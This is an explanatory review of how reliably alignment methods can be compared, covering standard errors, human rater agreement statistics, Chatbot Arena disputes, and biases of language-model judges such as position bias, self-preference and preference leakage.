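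Sampling several answers per prompt reduces the error further, because a model usually generates text with some randomness and a single answer may be unusually good or bad. In Miller's example of right-or-wrong questions with evenly spread difficulty, averaging two answers per question cuts the variance of a model's score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds in this example, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions. Pairing removes much of that remainder. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives an ordinary standard error of about 4 points, which pairing and averaging together reduce to 1 or 2.

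Miller advises against turning off the randomness in the model's output to get the same effect. Doing so changes the model's behavior, and it can even increase the variation between questions, because a question that the model would answer correctly 60% of the time then counts as fully correct.

### Variation between training runs

All of these standard errors describe two particular trained models. A paper about alignment methods usually makes the broader claim that training with A gives better models than training with B. Training also involves chance, and a lucky run can raise a model's score on many prompts at once. Pairing can't remove this variation because the two models were trained separately. Using more prompts or more answers per prompt can't remove it either.

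To see how much this could matter, suppose that repeated runs of either method would differ with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. This is an invented figure, but Tulu 3's three seeds differed by as much as 2.6 points in their average scores. With one run per method and the paired error from the example, the total standard error is

$$
\sqrt{1.7^2 + 1.5^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 2.7 \text{ points}
$$

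The gap would have to exceed about 5.3 points, so the 4-point lead would no longer be significant. With unlimited prompts, the first term would drop to zero, but the required gap would still be about 4.2 points. Training each method five times would reduce the contribution from training runs to less than half, but training would cost five times as much, which is probably why many papers report a single run.

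## How reliable human raters are

Researchers usually check a model judge against human ratings, but those ratings depend on who rates the answers, what the raters are told, whether they may check facts, and how they handle two answers that seem equally good. For example, one of AlpacaFarm's models described Otto von Bismarck as a mayor of Berlin. A rater who takes the time to search online will probably catch this error, but a crowdworker told to choose by personal preference could easily miss it.

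### Two designs with expert raters

These choices vary a lot even among experts who rate nearly the same prompts. Wang and colleagues had two of the people who wrote the 252 Self-Instruct tasks grade the answers. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) reused those tasks and added the Vicuna Team's 80 questions to test Tülu, a family of LLaMA models they had fine-tuned on a mixture of public instruction datasets.

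| | Wang and colleagues (Self-Instruct) | Wang, Ivison and colleagues (Tülu) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Two authors of the tasks | 18 researchers and students |
| Prompts | 252 | 332 |
| Question | How good is this answer, from A to D? | Is each answer acceptable, and which is more helpful? |
| Help with facts | A reference answer | Web search and other tools |
| Ties | Not needed, because each answer got its own grade | Allowed |
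| Reported agreement | 0.58 on the four grades, 0.75 on acceptable or not | 0.84 on acceptable or not, 0.72 on comparisons |

Both studies hid the models' names and shuffled the answers. Raters in Self-Instruct gave an A to a satisfying answer, a B to an acceptable one with minor flaws, a C to a relevant one with serious errors, and a D to an irrelevant or invalid one. One task was to complete a saying attributed to Einstein, "two things are infinite". The bare answer "the universe and human stupidity" got a B, a full sentence with the same content got an A, and the bare answer followed by repeated irrelevant text got a C. The C is easy to defend, but another careful rater could have swapped the A and the B.

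GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data came within 5 points of an early version of OpenAI's InstructGPT when ratings of A and B both counted as successes. It also clearly beat GPT-3 trained on older public datasets. The published scores come from only one of the two raters, although the other's ratings showed the same trends. Both raters had helped develop the method they were grading. Hiding the model names reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it, since raters can easily recognize plain GPT-3 when it fails to stop.

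In the Tülu study, human raters preferred the 65-billion-parameter (65B) Tülu to the 7B one, and ChatGPT to the 65B one. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a baseline's, the 7B Tülu scored 48.6% and a 65B model trained only on human-written data scored 43.4%, but the human raters found the 65B model's answers acceptable more often. This reversal could be due to the change of judge. It could also be due to the change of question, if the 65B model gave more usable answers but fewer impressive ones.

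### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

The agreement figures in the table are not directly comparable. *Raw agreement* is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. Some of this would happen by chance, and *Cohen's κ* (kappa) corrects for it:

$$
\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}
$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same share of each verdict but assigned the verdicts at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters judge 100 answers and disagree on 20, and each rater is stricter on 10 of those.

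| | Both accept | Both reject | Disagree | Raw agreement | Cohen's κ | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed answers | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mostly good answers | 75 | 5 | 20 | 80% | 0.22 | 0.73 |

In the first row, each rater accepts half of the answers, so chance agreement is 50% and κ is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. In the second, each accepts 85%, so chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% and κ is only 0.22. The low value reflects a real problem, because both raters rejected only five of the 25 answers that at least one of them rejected.

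*Gwet's AC1* also corrects for chance agreement. With two possible verdicts, it sets chance agreement at $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of answers accepted. This is small when nearly all verdicts are the same, so AC1 stays high in the second row. A paper can therefore report 0.80, 0.22 or 0.73 for the same judgments, depending on the statistic it uses.

Self-Instruct reports agreement as Cohen's κ, which counts a disagreement between grades A and B as heavily as one between A and D. This partly explains why κ is lower on four grades than on two. Self-Instruct also reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between the raters' grades, so most disagreements were probably between neighboring grades.

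The Tülu agreement figures, 0.84 on whether an answer is acceptable and 0.72 on comparisons, are not corrected for chance and come from about 120 prompts that two people rated. If those raters accepted three quarters of the answers, 0.84 would correspond to a κ of about 0.57, below Self-Instruct's 0.75. For comparisons, a pair of raters scored one point if they gave the same verdict, half a point if only one of them chose a tie, and zero otherwise. Random choices would average at least 0.5 on this scale, so correcting for chance lowers 0.72 to at most 0.44.

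When two answers are both acceptable, raters may have little except taste to help them choose, even though comparison is supposed to be the easier task. Wang, Ivison and colleagues concluded that some earlier human evaluations with few examples were probably unreliable.

### Crowdworkers and imitation models

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitation models, mostly on conversations that people had shared online. They recruited 71 crowdworkers to compare the answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, collected three ratings per prompt and took the majority. The raters judged about 70% of the imitation model's answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

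The "equal or better" figure includes ties. If 30% of the model's answers were better than ChatGPT's, 40% tied and 30% worse, the figure would be 70% for both models, and the win rate with ties counted as half would be 50%. The result was still surprisingly good for a model with at most 13 billion parameters, but it doesn't mean that raters preferred the model to ChatGPT.

Gudibande and colleagues then tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with known answers. These are the percentages correct.

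| Training after pretraining | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31 on the test. Fine-tuning on broad imitation data made the models less accurate, while fine-tuning on 6,000 examples resembling the test made them much more accurate. The broad data mainly taught style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, close to the 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the imitation model gave a neat overview, a list of differences and a summary, but all of it was wrong.

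The design probably made such failures harder to see. Gudibande and colleagues left out coding prompts because crowdworkers couldn't reliably review them, so the human evaluation didn't cover an area where the imitation models were weak.

Imitation may teach more than style. When Wang, Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on ShareGPT, its score rose from 14.5% to 27.0% on school mathematics problems and from 42.3% to 49.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. But with five worked examples in the prompt, the setting that Gudibande and colleagues used, the MMLU gain was only 1.3 points. Much of the 7-point gain may therefore have come from practice in answering questions rather than new knowledge.

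The drop on Natural Questions also doesn't prove that the crowdworkers misjudged the answers to the 255 prompts, because those prompts were different questions. Showing that raters miss errors requires checking the same answers they rated.

### Confident answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important, and another group mark specific errors in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

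Agreement between raters, measured by AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. Refusals are easier to spot, but the 0.94 is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. In a later part of the study, raters marked 3.5% of ordinary answers as refusals. Two people who each marked a random 3.5% of answers would have an AC1 of about 0.93.

To test whether raters were paying attention, the researchers also included answers that belonged to a different prompt. Raters scored these lower more than 97% of the time, so they clearly were. But they also marked more factual errors in these answers, even though they were told to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. A bad first impression apparently affected their judgment of accuracy, which should have been separate.

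To test how tone affects raters, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made models answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. They checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them when the answer was assertive. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

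Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. This alone doesn't show bias, because a confident tone may be justified in good answers. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence of bias, although they knew the hypothesis and could probably recognize the tone.

A comparison of alignment methods can mislead if one method makes a model more assertive and raters mistake this for accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found a hint of this in Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF. It sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute this to the training method.

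### What disagreement can mean

Careful raters may disagree because the prompt leaves something open. A request for a travel blog post about Hawaii doesn't specify a length or an audience, so one rater may reasonably want prices and bus routes while another wants atmosphere.

A majority vote hides this kind of disagreement. Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter answer on every prompt. A method that writes shorter answers then wins 60% of individual judgments, 65% of majority votes among three people, and nearly all the votes of a very large panel. The method is equally popular in each case, so researchers who use majority votes should also report how the individual judgments split.

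Raters may also interpret the same word differently. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater may be consistent, so asking them again would not reveal the problem. A clearer question is the remedy, but it won't help when raters understand the question in the same way and disagree because their values differ. Averaging those raters' answers into one preference loses information.

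Drawing on decades of survey research, Ghafouri and colleagues mainly argue that some recorded preferences are not stable attitudes at all, because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. They distinguish these *non-attitudes* from *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Other inconsistent ratings come from measurement faults, such as careless reading, or reflect real preferences that are not yet settled.

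Ghafouri and colleagues draw their evidence from two datasets in which people rated similar items more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale for 20% of near-duplicate pairs. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical content and attributed 25 to non-attitudes (ratings with no real opinion behind them) and 14 to constructed preferences (opinions formed while rating). These counts cover only ratings already known to be inconsistent, so they don't show that most human preference ratings lack a real opinion.

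In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. More consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency isn't just random noise. But someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale's upper limit may explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores. The changed verdicts also don't show that the remaining raters were right.

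On another view, a person who picks answer A three times out of four has a weak preference for it, and averaging many judgments recovers that preference. AlpacaFarm makes a similar assumption by treating each choice as a noisy sign of an unseen reward. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this view for many constructed preferences, but not when there is no preference to recover or when the choice depends on wording or order.

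People probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, as in most comparisons between a pretrained model and an assistant. Comparing two similar alignment methods is harder because their answers often differ only slightly. Researchers could cheaply check how stable raters' choices are by showing them some of the same pairs again on another day, with the answers in the opposite order.

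### Chatbot Arena as a yardstick

Chatbot Arena, the usual standard for judging cheaper benchmarks, has far more raters than any of these studies, but it doesn't select them or tell them what counts as a good answer. The raters also write the prompts, so the ranking depends on who takes part.

According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), users are disproportionately developers, which may make puzzles and mathematics problems too common. One released sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changes over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a benchmark with only English prompts may match one year's overall ranking better than another's.

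Voters also respond to style. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labeled data, reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It blamed voters for rewarding confident tone and formatting over correct answers. Surge AI has a commercial interest in this criticism, and even experts often disagree on close pairs. Still, the criticism fits Hosking and colleagues' results, and Arena-Hard's builders thought style important enough to correct for.

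*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive typical users find the answers. That may be partly true, but the evidence it cites is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which is mainly about unequal access.

Singh and colleagues examined about two million comparisons. They found that a few companies could test many unreleased versions of a model on the site and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site. As an experiment, they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them.

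LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the two scores' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

The size of the advantage is in dispute. LMArena estimates that it is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and shrinks as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues' simulation gave about 50 points for 20 versions, but LMArena objects that this result depends on how much variation they assumed. If 27 identical copies had errors as large as those in the Cohere test, the highest-scoring copy would initially score roughly 20 points too high.

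Real versions differ, and LMArena argues that a benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is reasonable if the version that voters like best is also better elsewhere. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, had complained that the operators' first replies skipped the cherry-picking problem, which gives companies a reason to game the ranking. For companies that had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena later promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. New votes correct for luck but not for choosing a version that suits voters' tastes.

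LMArena also denied favoring large companies and said that any developer could test unreleased models, subject to capacity. Singh and colleagues saw no academic laboratory doing so between January and March 2025. LMArena also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' paper gives 8.9%, but only for fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for models with only open weights brings their total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

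Access to Chatbot Arena data can strongly affect a comparison of alignment methods. Singh and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on the same 7B model three times, changing only the share of Arena data. With GPT-4o as the judge, the win rate against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Arena-Hard's prompts rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%, while MMLU scores fell slightly.

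LMArena objects that a model judge on 500 fixed prompts is not the same as human votes on the live site. This fairly limits what the experiment can show about Chatbot Arena, but many papers use Arena-Hard itself to compare methods. A laboratory with plenty of Arena data could use ordinary SFT, gain 26 points on Arena-Hard because of the data, and wrongly credit its training method.

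## How reliable model judges are

Model judges are cheaper than human raters, but researchers rarely check them before relying on them. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of text-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

### One judging call

A judging call is a single request to a language model. The prompt template has fixed instructions and slots for the user's request and the two answers. The instructions describe the judge's task, specify whether the judge should explain its reasoning, and set a verdict format that a program can read.

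*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) includes a complete judge template. The judge writes an explanation of two to four sentences and then the number 1 or 2. This is an ordinary pairwise judgment, except that the judge has to say which answer came from the more capable model instead of which answer is better.

The request was a multiple-choice physics question, and both answers gave the right option. The first answer, from the small open model gpt-oss-20b, gave a short standard argument. The second, from the stronger GLM-5.2, derived the result step by step. The judge, Kimi K2 Thinking, chose the second answer because of its derivation. The researchers then swapped the order of the answers in another call, and the judge chose GLM-5.2's answer again.

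The verdict was consistent, but GLM-5.2's derivation gave the sum of the squares of 1 and −1 as 1 instead of 2. The judge missed this error in both orders and once called the logic sound. When it rated the two answers separately on a scale from 1 to 10, it gave both a 6.

Zheng and colleagues have the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders. They count a win only when the judge picks the same answer both times, and otherwise record a tie. Making one call per prompt with a random order takes half as many judge calls, and the effect of order balances out over many prompts. For MT-Bench's two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues put both complete conversations into one prompt, because GPT-4 sometimes failed to locate the earlier answers when the turns were split.

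Model judges can also be more reliable when they solve the problem before giving a verdict. In a test with ten math questions, each judged twice with the order of the two answers swapped, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. This fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, as Arena-Hard's prompt does, and to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate call and the researchers put that solution into the judging prompt as a reference. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems by itself, but seeing a wrong answer often led it to repeat the mistake.

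### Agreement with people

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues published the figures that made model judges respectable. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on MT-Bench answers from six models. These are the results for the first turn.

| | Ties left out | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human | 85% | 66% |
| Two humans | 81% | 63% |
| Random verdicts | 50% | 33% |

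GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with each other. This figure overstates its reliability because it leaves out 36% of the comparisons, including those on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped. The figure is also an average over easy and hard comparisons. Agreement was nearly 100% when one model was much better than the other, but only about 70% when the two were close, as models made by applying different alignment methods to the same pretrained model often are.

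When people who disagreed with GPT-4's judgment read its explanation, they found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have covered things they had missed, or may simply have been persuasive.

Newer judges barely improve on these figures. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026, on 2,391 of the MT-Bench comparisons. With ties left out, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.38 and 0.51.

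The paper treats the whole gap between 85% and 0.5 as the effect of correcting for chance. But κ apparently includes ties, while the percentages exclude them, so they cover different sets of comparisons. The 2023 figures that include ties are a better comparison. If chance agreement is 33%, GPT-4's 66% corresponds to a κ of about 0.49, and the 63% between two humans to about 0.45. By this measure, the best judges of 2026 agree with people about as well as GPT-4 did.

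This probably reflects the votes more than the judges, because no judge can agree closely with people who often disagree with each other. Norman and colleagues also tested the same judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs labeled for correctness. Scores ranged from 65% to 96%. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest κ on MT-Bench but came 20th of 21 on JudgeBench, so high agreement on MT-Bench is a poor reason to choose a judge.

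### Position bias

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of its position. Researchers measure it by having the judge compare the same two answers twice, swapping their order the second time. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of similar answers from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs and chose whichever answer came first on 30%. Claude v1 was consistent on 24%.

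Two common statistics, the share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped and the net preference for a position, can give very different impressions. Suppose a judge changes its verdict on 20 of 100 pairs, choosing whichever answer came first on ten of them and whichever came second on the other ten. Its net preference is zero, although a fifth of its verdicts depend on the order.

Norman and colleagues report each judge's net preference for one answer position on MT-Bench, measured as the distance from an even split. It was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which means that one position won about 69% of Qwen's comparisons. Larger and newer judges generally did better, but GPT-5.4 still had a net preference of 0.083.

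The share of changed verdicts is much higher, especially when the answers are similar. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 judges compare every pair in both orders. The answers came from six models of different strength in one version and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the other. The table gives the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts.

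| Judge | Answers from six models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Human raters | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The right-hand column is more relevant to comparisons of alignment methods, because two methods that start from the same SFT model tend to produce similar answers. The figures include changes to or from a tie and some randomness in the judges' output, so order does not explain all of the inconsistency. The human figures also include disagreement between people, because different people judged the two orders, so they are not quite comparable with the figures for model judges.

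Position bias also depends on the task, so a judge that does well in one study may do badly in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a net position preference of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on text summaries, the order affected its verdict on 908 pairs. It chose the second answer both times on 794 of these and the first both times on one. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o mini chose the same position in both orders for 78.7% of pairs on one dataset. Other recent results are in the same range as those of Feng and colleagues. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, swapping the answers changed 24% of verdicts for the steadiest of eight judges and 31% on average. *FiRE* (2026) found that more than 30% of judgments of English-to-Chinese translations changed, although reasoning models were generally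 steadier.

### What swapping does and does not fix

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the verdicts. This removes the advantage of being in the favored position, but it leaves a less obvious problem, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, work out mathematically. They extend the Bradley-Terry model with two numbers for each judge:

$$
P(\text{first answer wins}) = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{second}}) + \beta\big)
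$$

Here $s$ is the score of the model that wrote the answer, $\gamma$ is the judge's sensitivity to differences in quality, and $\beta$ is its preference for the answer shown first. The full model also has terms for length and for answers from the judge's own model family.

A judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time has a $\beta$ of about 2.2. If an unbiased judge would choose the better of two answers 73% of the time, this judge chooses it 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% when it comes second, an average of 60%. The bias therefore shrinks the better answer's lead over an even split from 23 points to 10. For answers of nearly equal quality, the measured sensitivity is multiplied by $1 - D^2$, where $D$ is the rate at which the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the rate at which it picks the second. Here $D$ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8,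 so only 36% of the sensitivity remains.

Recording a tie when the verdicts conflict has the same effect as averaging them, since a tie counts as half a win. Two alignment methods compared this way should keep their order, but the benchmark needs more prompts to detect the difference. For most judges, the loss of sensitivity is small. Among 15 judges in one dataset, averaging preserved a median of 93% of the sensitivity that Liu and colleagues estimated with the position term, but only 54% for Llama 4 Scout.

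Position bias can also change the ranking if the order in which judges see the answers is not balanced. Liu and colleagues reanalyzed verdicts from 20 model judges on MT-Bench. Scores fitted without a term for position bias put Claude v1 first and GPT-4 second. When they added the term, only these two models swapped places, and the order of all six models matched the one they calculated from 1,689 human votes. The correction improved predictions of individual human votes only slightly.

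Collecting more verdicts with the same imbalance would not have helped. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby et al., 2026) makes the same point about judge biases in general. Researchers running a new benchmark can avoid most of the problem by showing the judge every pair in both orders. A statistical correction is more useful for verdicts already collected without this step.

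Other remedies try to make the judge itself more consistent. Feng and colleagues had judges write a list of criteria once per question and apply it to every pair of answers. This reduced inconsistency by 16%, which suggests that judges otherwise change their criteria from pair to pair. Combining the verdicts of three different models reduced inconsistency by 2% to 13% compared with the best of the three alone. Having several copies of one model debate the answers usually increased it.

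### Self-preference and formatting

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers or those of related models. It is harder to measure than position bias because the judge's own answers may be better. Zheng and colleagues compared model judges' verdicts with human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave itself one about 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Some judges also favored other companies' models. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to say whether self-preference existed. It is difficult to run a clean experiment because researchers would have to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

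More recent evidence suggests that self-preference has a small average effect compared with position bias. On MT-Bench, adding a term for position to Liu and colleagues' model reduced its error in predicting new verdicts by 16%, while adding a term for shared model family reduced it by less than 0.1%. But a judge from a different family than every tested model can't show self-preference, so the average could be small even if a few judges have a strong self-preference.

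Liu and colleagues also prove that judges from only two families can't separate self-preference from real differences in quality when all the tested models come from those families too. Suppose judges from companies A and B each prefer their own company's model on 60% of prompts. Two explanations fit these verdicts equally well. The models may be equally good and both judges biased, or A's model may be better, with A's judge neutral and B's judge about twice as biased as in the first explanation. A judge from a third company can distinguish these explanations if it isn't biased toward either family. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also cite work by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller, more varied judges reduced self-preference and correlated better with human judgment than a single judge.

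There is less evidence on formatting. Norman and colleagues checked whether position and length affected their 21 judges, and found almost no effect of length, but they didn't check headings, bold text or lists. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators preferred answers with lists, but those answers may also have been more complete, so the lists themselves may not explain the preference. Changing the formatting on purpose is a better test. Arena-Hard did this with markdown, and the raw score barely moved, which is mildly reassuring about one judge. Besides using style control, researchers could remove the markdown from both answers before judging, but this would penalize a method that has learned to format well.

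### Preference leakage

A judge can also favor a model trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examined three relationships between a judge and the model that generated the training data: they may be the same model, one may be derived from the other, or both may belong to the same family. Across several models and benchmarks, judges favored "student" models trained on data from a related generator. The researchers also found this bias harder to detect than those already known. A student has its own name and often a different developer, so a reader who checks only for self-preference would miss the bias.

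A model fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers probably learns some of GPT-4's habits, such as how it opens an answer, what it includes and when it adds a warning. A GPT-4 judge may then rate that model's answers higher for the same reasons it rates its own higher.

A judge's bias can make one alignment method look better than another when the two are equally good. Suppose this bias adds five points to the win rate of any model trained on answers from models related to the judge. If methods A and B both use those answers, both gain about five points and the comparison stays roughly fair. If A uses them while B uses answers written by people, A leads by five points, and the paper would probably attribute that lead to the training method.

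A judge's bias may not cancel out even when methods use the same data, because some methods imitate the data more closely than others. SFT trains a model to copy the example answers, while a prompting method such as URIAL uses only a few of them. The judge's preferences can also leak into the training data, as when GPT-4 judges a model trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 annotated.

Leakage may also help explain the reversal in the Tülu study, where GPT-4 favored the 7B model but human raters favored the 65B one. The 7B model's training mixture included answers from OpenAI's models, while the 65B model's contained only human-written data.

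The best protection against judge bias is to train both methods on the same data and use a judge unrelated to the model that generated it. If that is impossible, researchers can repeat the test with judges from several model families. A lead that holds up only with judges from the same family as the data generator is suspicious.

### How much the choice of judge matters

Two studies from October 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about how reliable model judges are. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten reasoning models as judges with different prompts and settings. In one task, the judges were given the correct answers to difficult exam questions and marked 600 responses as correct or incorrect. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, and no combination of model, prompt and reasoning effort fell below 92.7%. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers treated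 a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the combinations agreed on it.

The judges differed much more in the kind of mistakes they made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define *leniency* as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Changing the model shifted leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. Replacing a minimal prompt with a long, detailed one lowered it from 81.3% to 52.4%, while changing the amount of reasoning made almost no difference.

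A shift of 56 points sounds enormous, but it applies only to the errors. If a judge has error rate $e$ and leniency $\ell$, the score it reports differs from the true score by

$$
e\,\ell - e\,(1-\ell) = e\,(2\ell - 1)
$$

A judge with a 3.5% error rate makes 21 errors on 600 answers. If 19 are false passes and 2 are false fails, the reported score is 2.8 points (17 answers) too high. If 7 are false passes and 14 are false fails, the score is 1.2 points (7 answers) too low. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore report scores 4 points apart, which is enough to spoil a comparison between papers that use different judges. Within one paper, most of the error affects both methods, but a lenient judge still helps the weaker method more, because that method has more wrong answers to pass.

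The physics example comes from the other study, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*. Its judges compared pairs of correct solutions, and the researchers used the verdicts to predict how well each model would do on harder problems. Replacing the judge changed the mean squared error of these predictions by a median of 0.30. The researchers call this small because the errors of pairwise judging and a baseline that predicted the same ability for every model differed by 1.09.

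The main difference is calibration. In the saturation study, the researchers first ran each judge on models of known ability and measured how strongly its verdicts responded to differences in ability. They used this measurement to convert verdicts on new models into predictions, so a judge that reacted weakly to quality did not automatically give worse results. They also considered only the three strongest earlier models as judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used their judges' verdicts unadjusted, as most benchmarks do.

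The measures also differ. Leniency describes the direction of a few errors, whereas the saturation study combined many verdicts into one prediction per model. The judge's effect was small only when compared with a crude baseline. Pairwise judging had an average error of 0.26, so a change of 0.30 is larger than the typical error.

Calibration can also fail when new models differ in kind from those used to calibrate the judge. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models, with an average error of 6.20, compared to 0.24 for ordinary models from the same period. An alignment method that changes how a model writes could cause a similar, though probably smaller, problem.

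Neither study tested win rates between two alignment methods. The easiest way to check such a comparison is to repeat it with a second and third judge from different companies. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend combining two or three models. In their other task, rating the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, averaging three judges reduced the average deviation from human ratings by more than a third. In the saturation study, a panel was hardly better than one well-chosen judge, but choosing that judge required models whose ability was already known.

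### Consistent judges can be wrong

A judge that repeats its verdicts can still agree poorly with human raters. Consistency is easy to measure, though, so researchers may be tempted to report it as evidence that a judge works. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small judges that can run on a personal computer, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. But their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average scores of nine human raters. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average.

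Noise in the human scores can't explain this, because the raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, far better than the agreement in most studies of human preferences. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, and their faults may have been obvious to people. The exact correlations are therefore weak evidence about how well strong judges compare good answers. But larger judges can be consistently wrong too. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost perfectly repeatable on MT-Bench despite a net position preference of 0.125. A judge that always picked the first answer would also be perfectly repeatable. Model judges have also given high win rates to answers that were unrelated to the prompt and identical for every prompt.

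Inconsistency is still a useful sign that a judge is unreliable. If a judge prefers answer A in one order and answer B in the other, at least one verdict must be wrong. Across 13 judges, Feng and colleagues found that inconsistency had a correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on questions with known preferences. Swapping the order of the answers can be an easy way to rule out a bad judge, but passing this test doesn't show that a judge is good.

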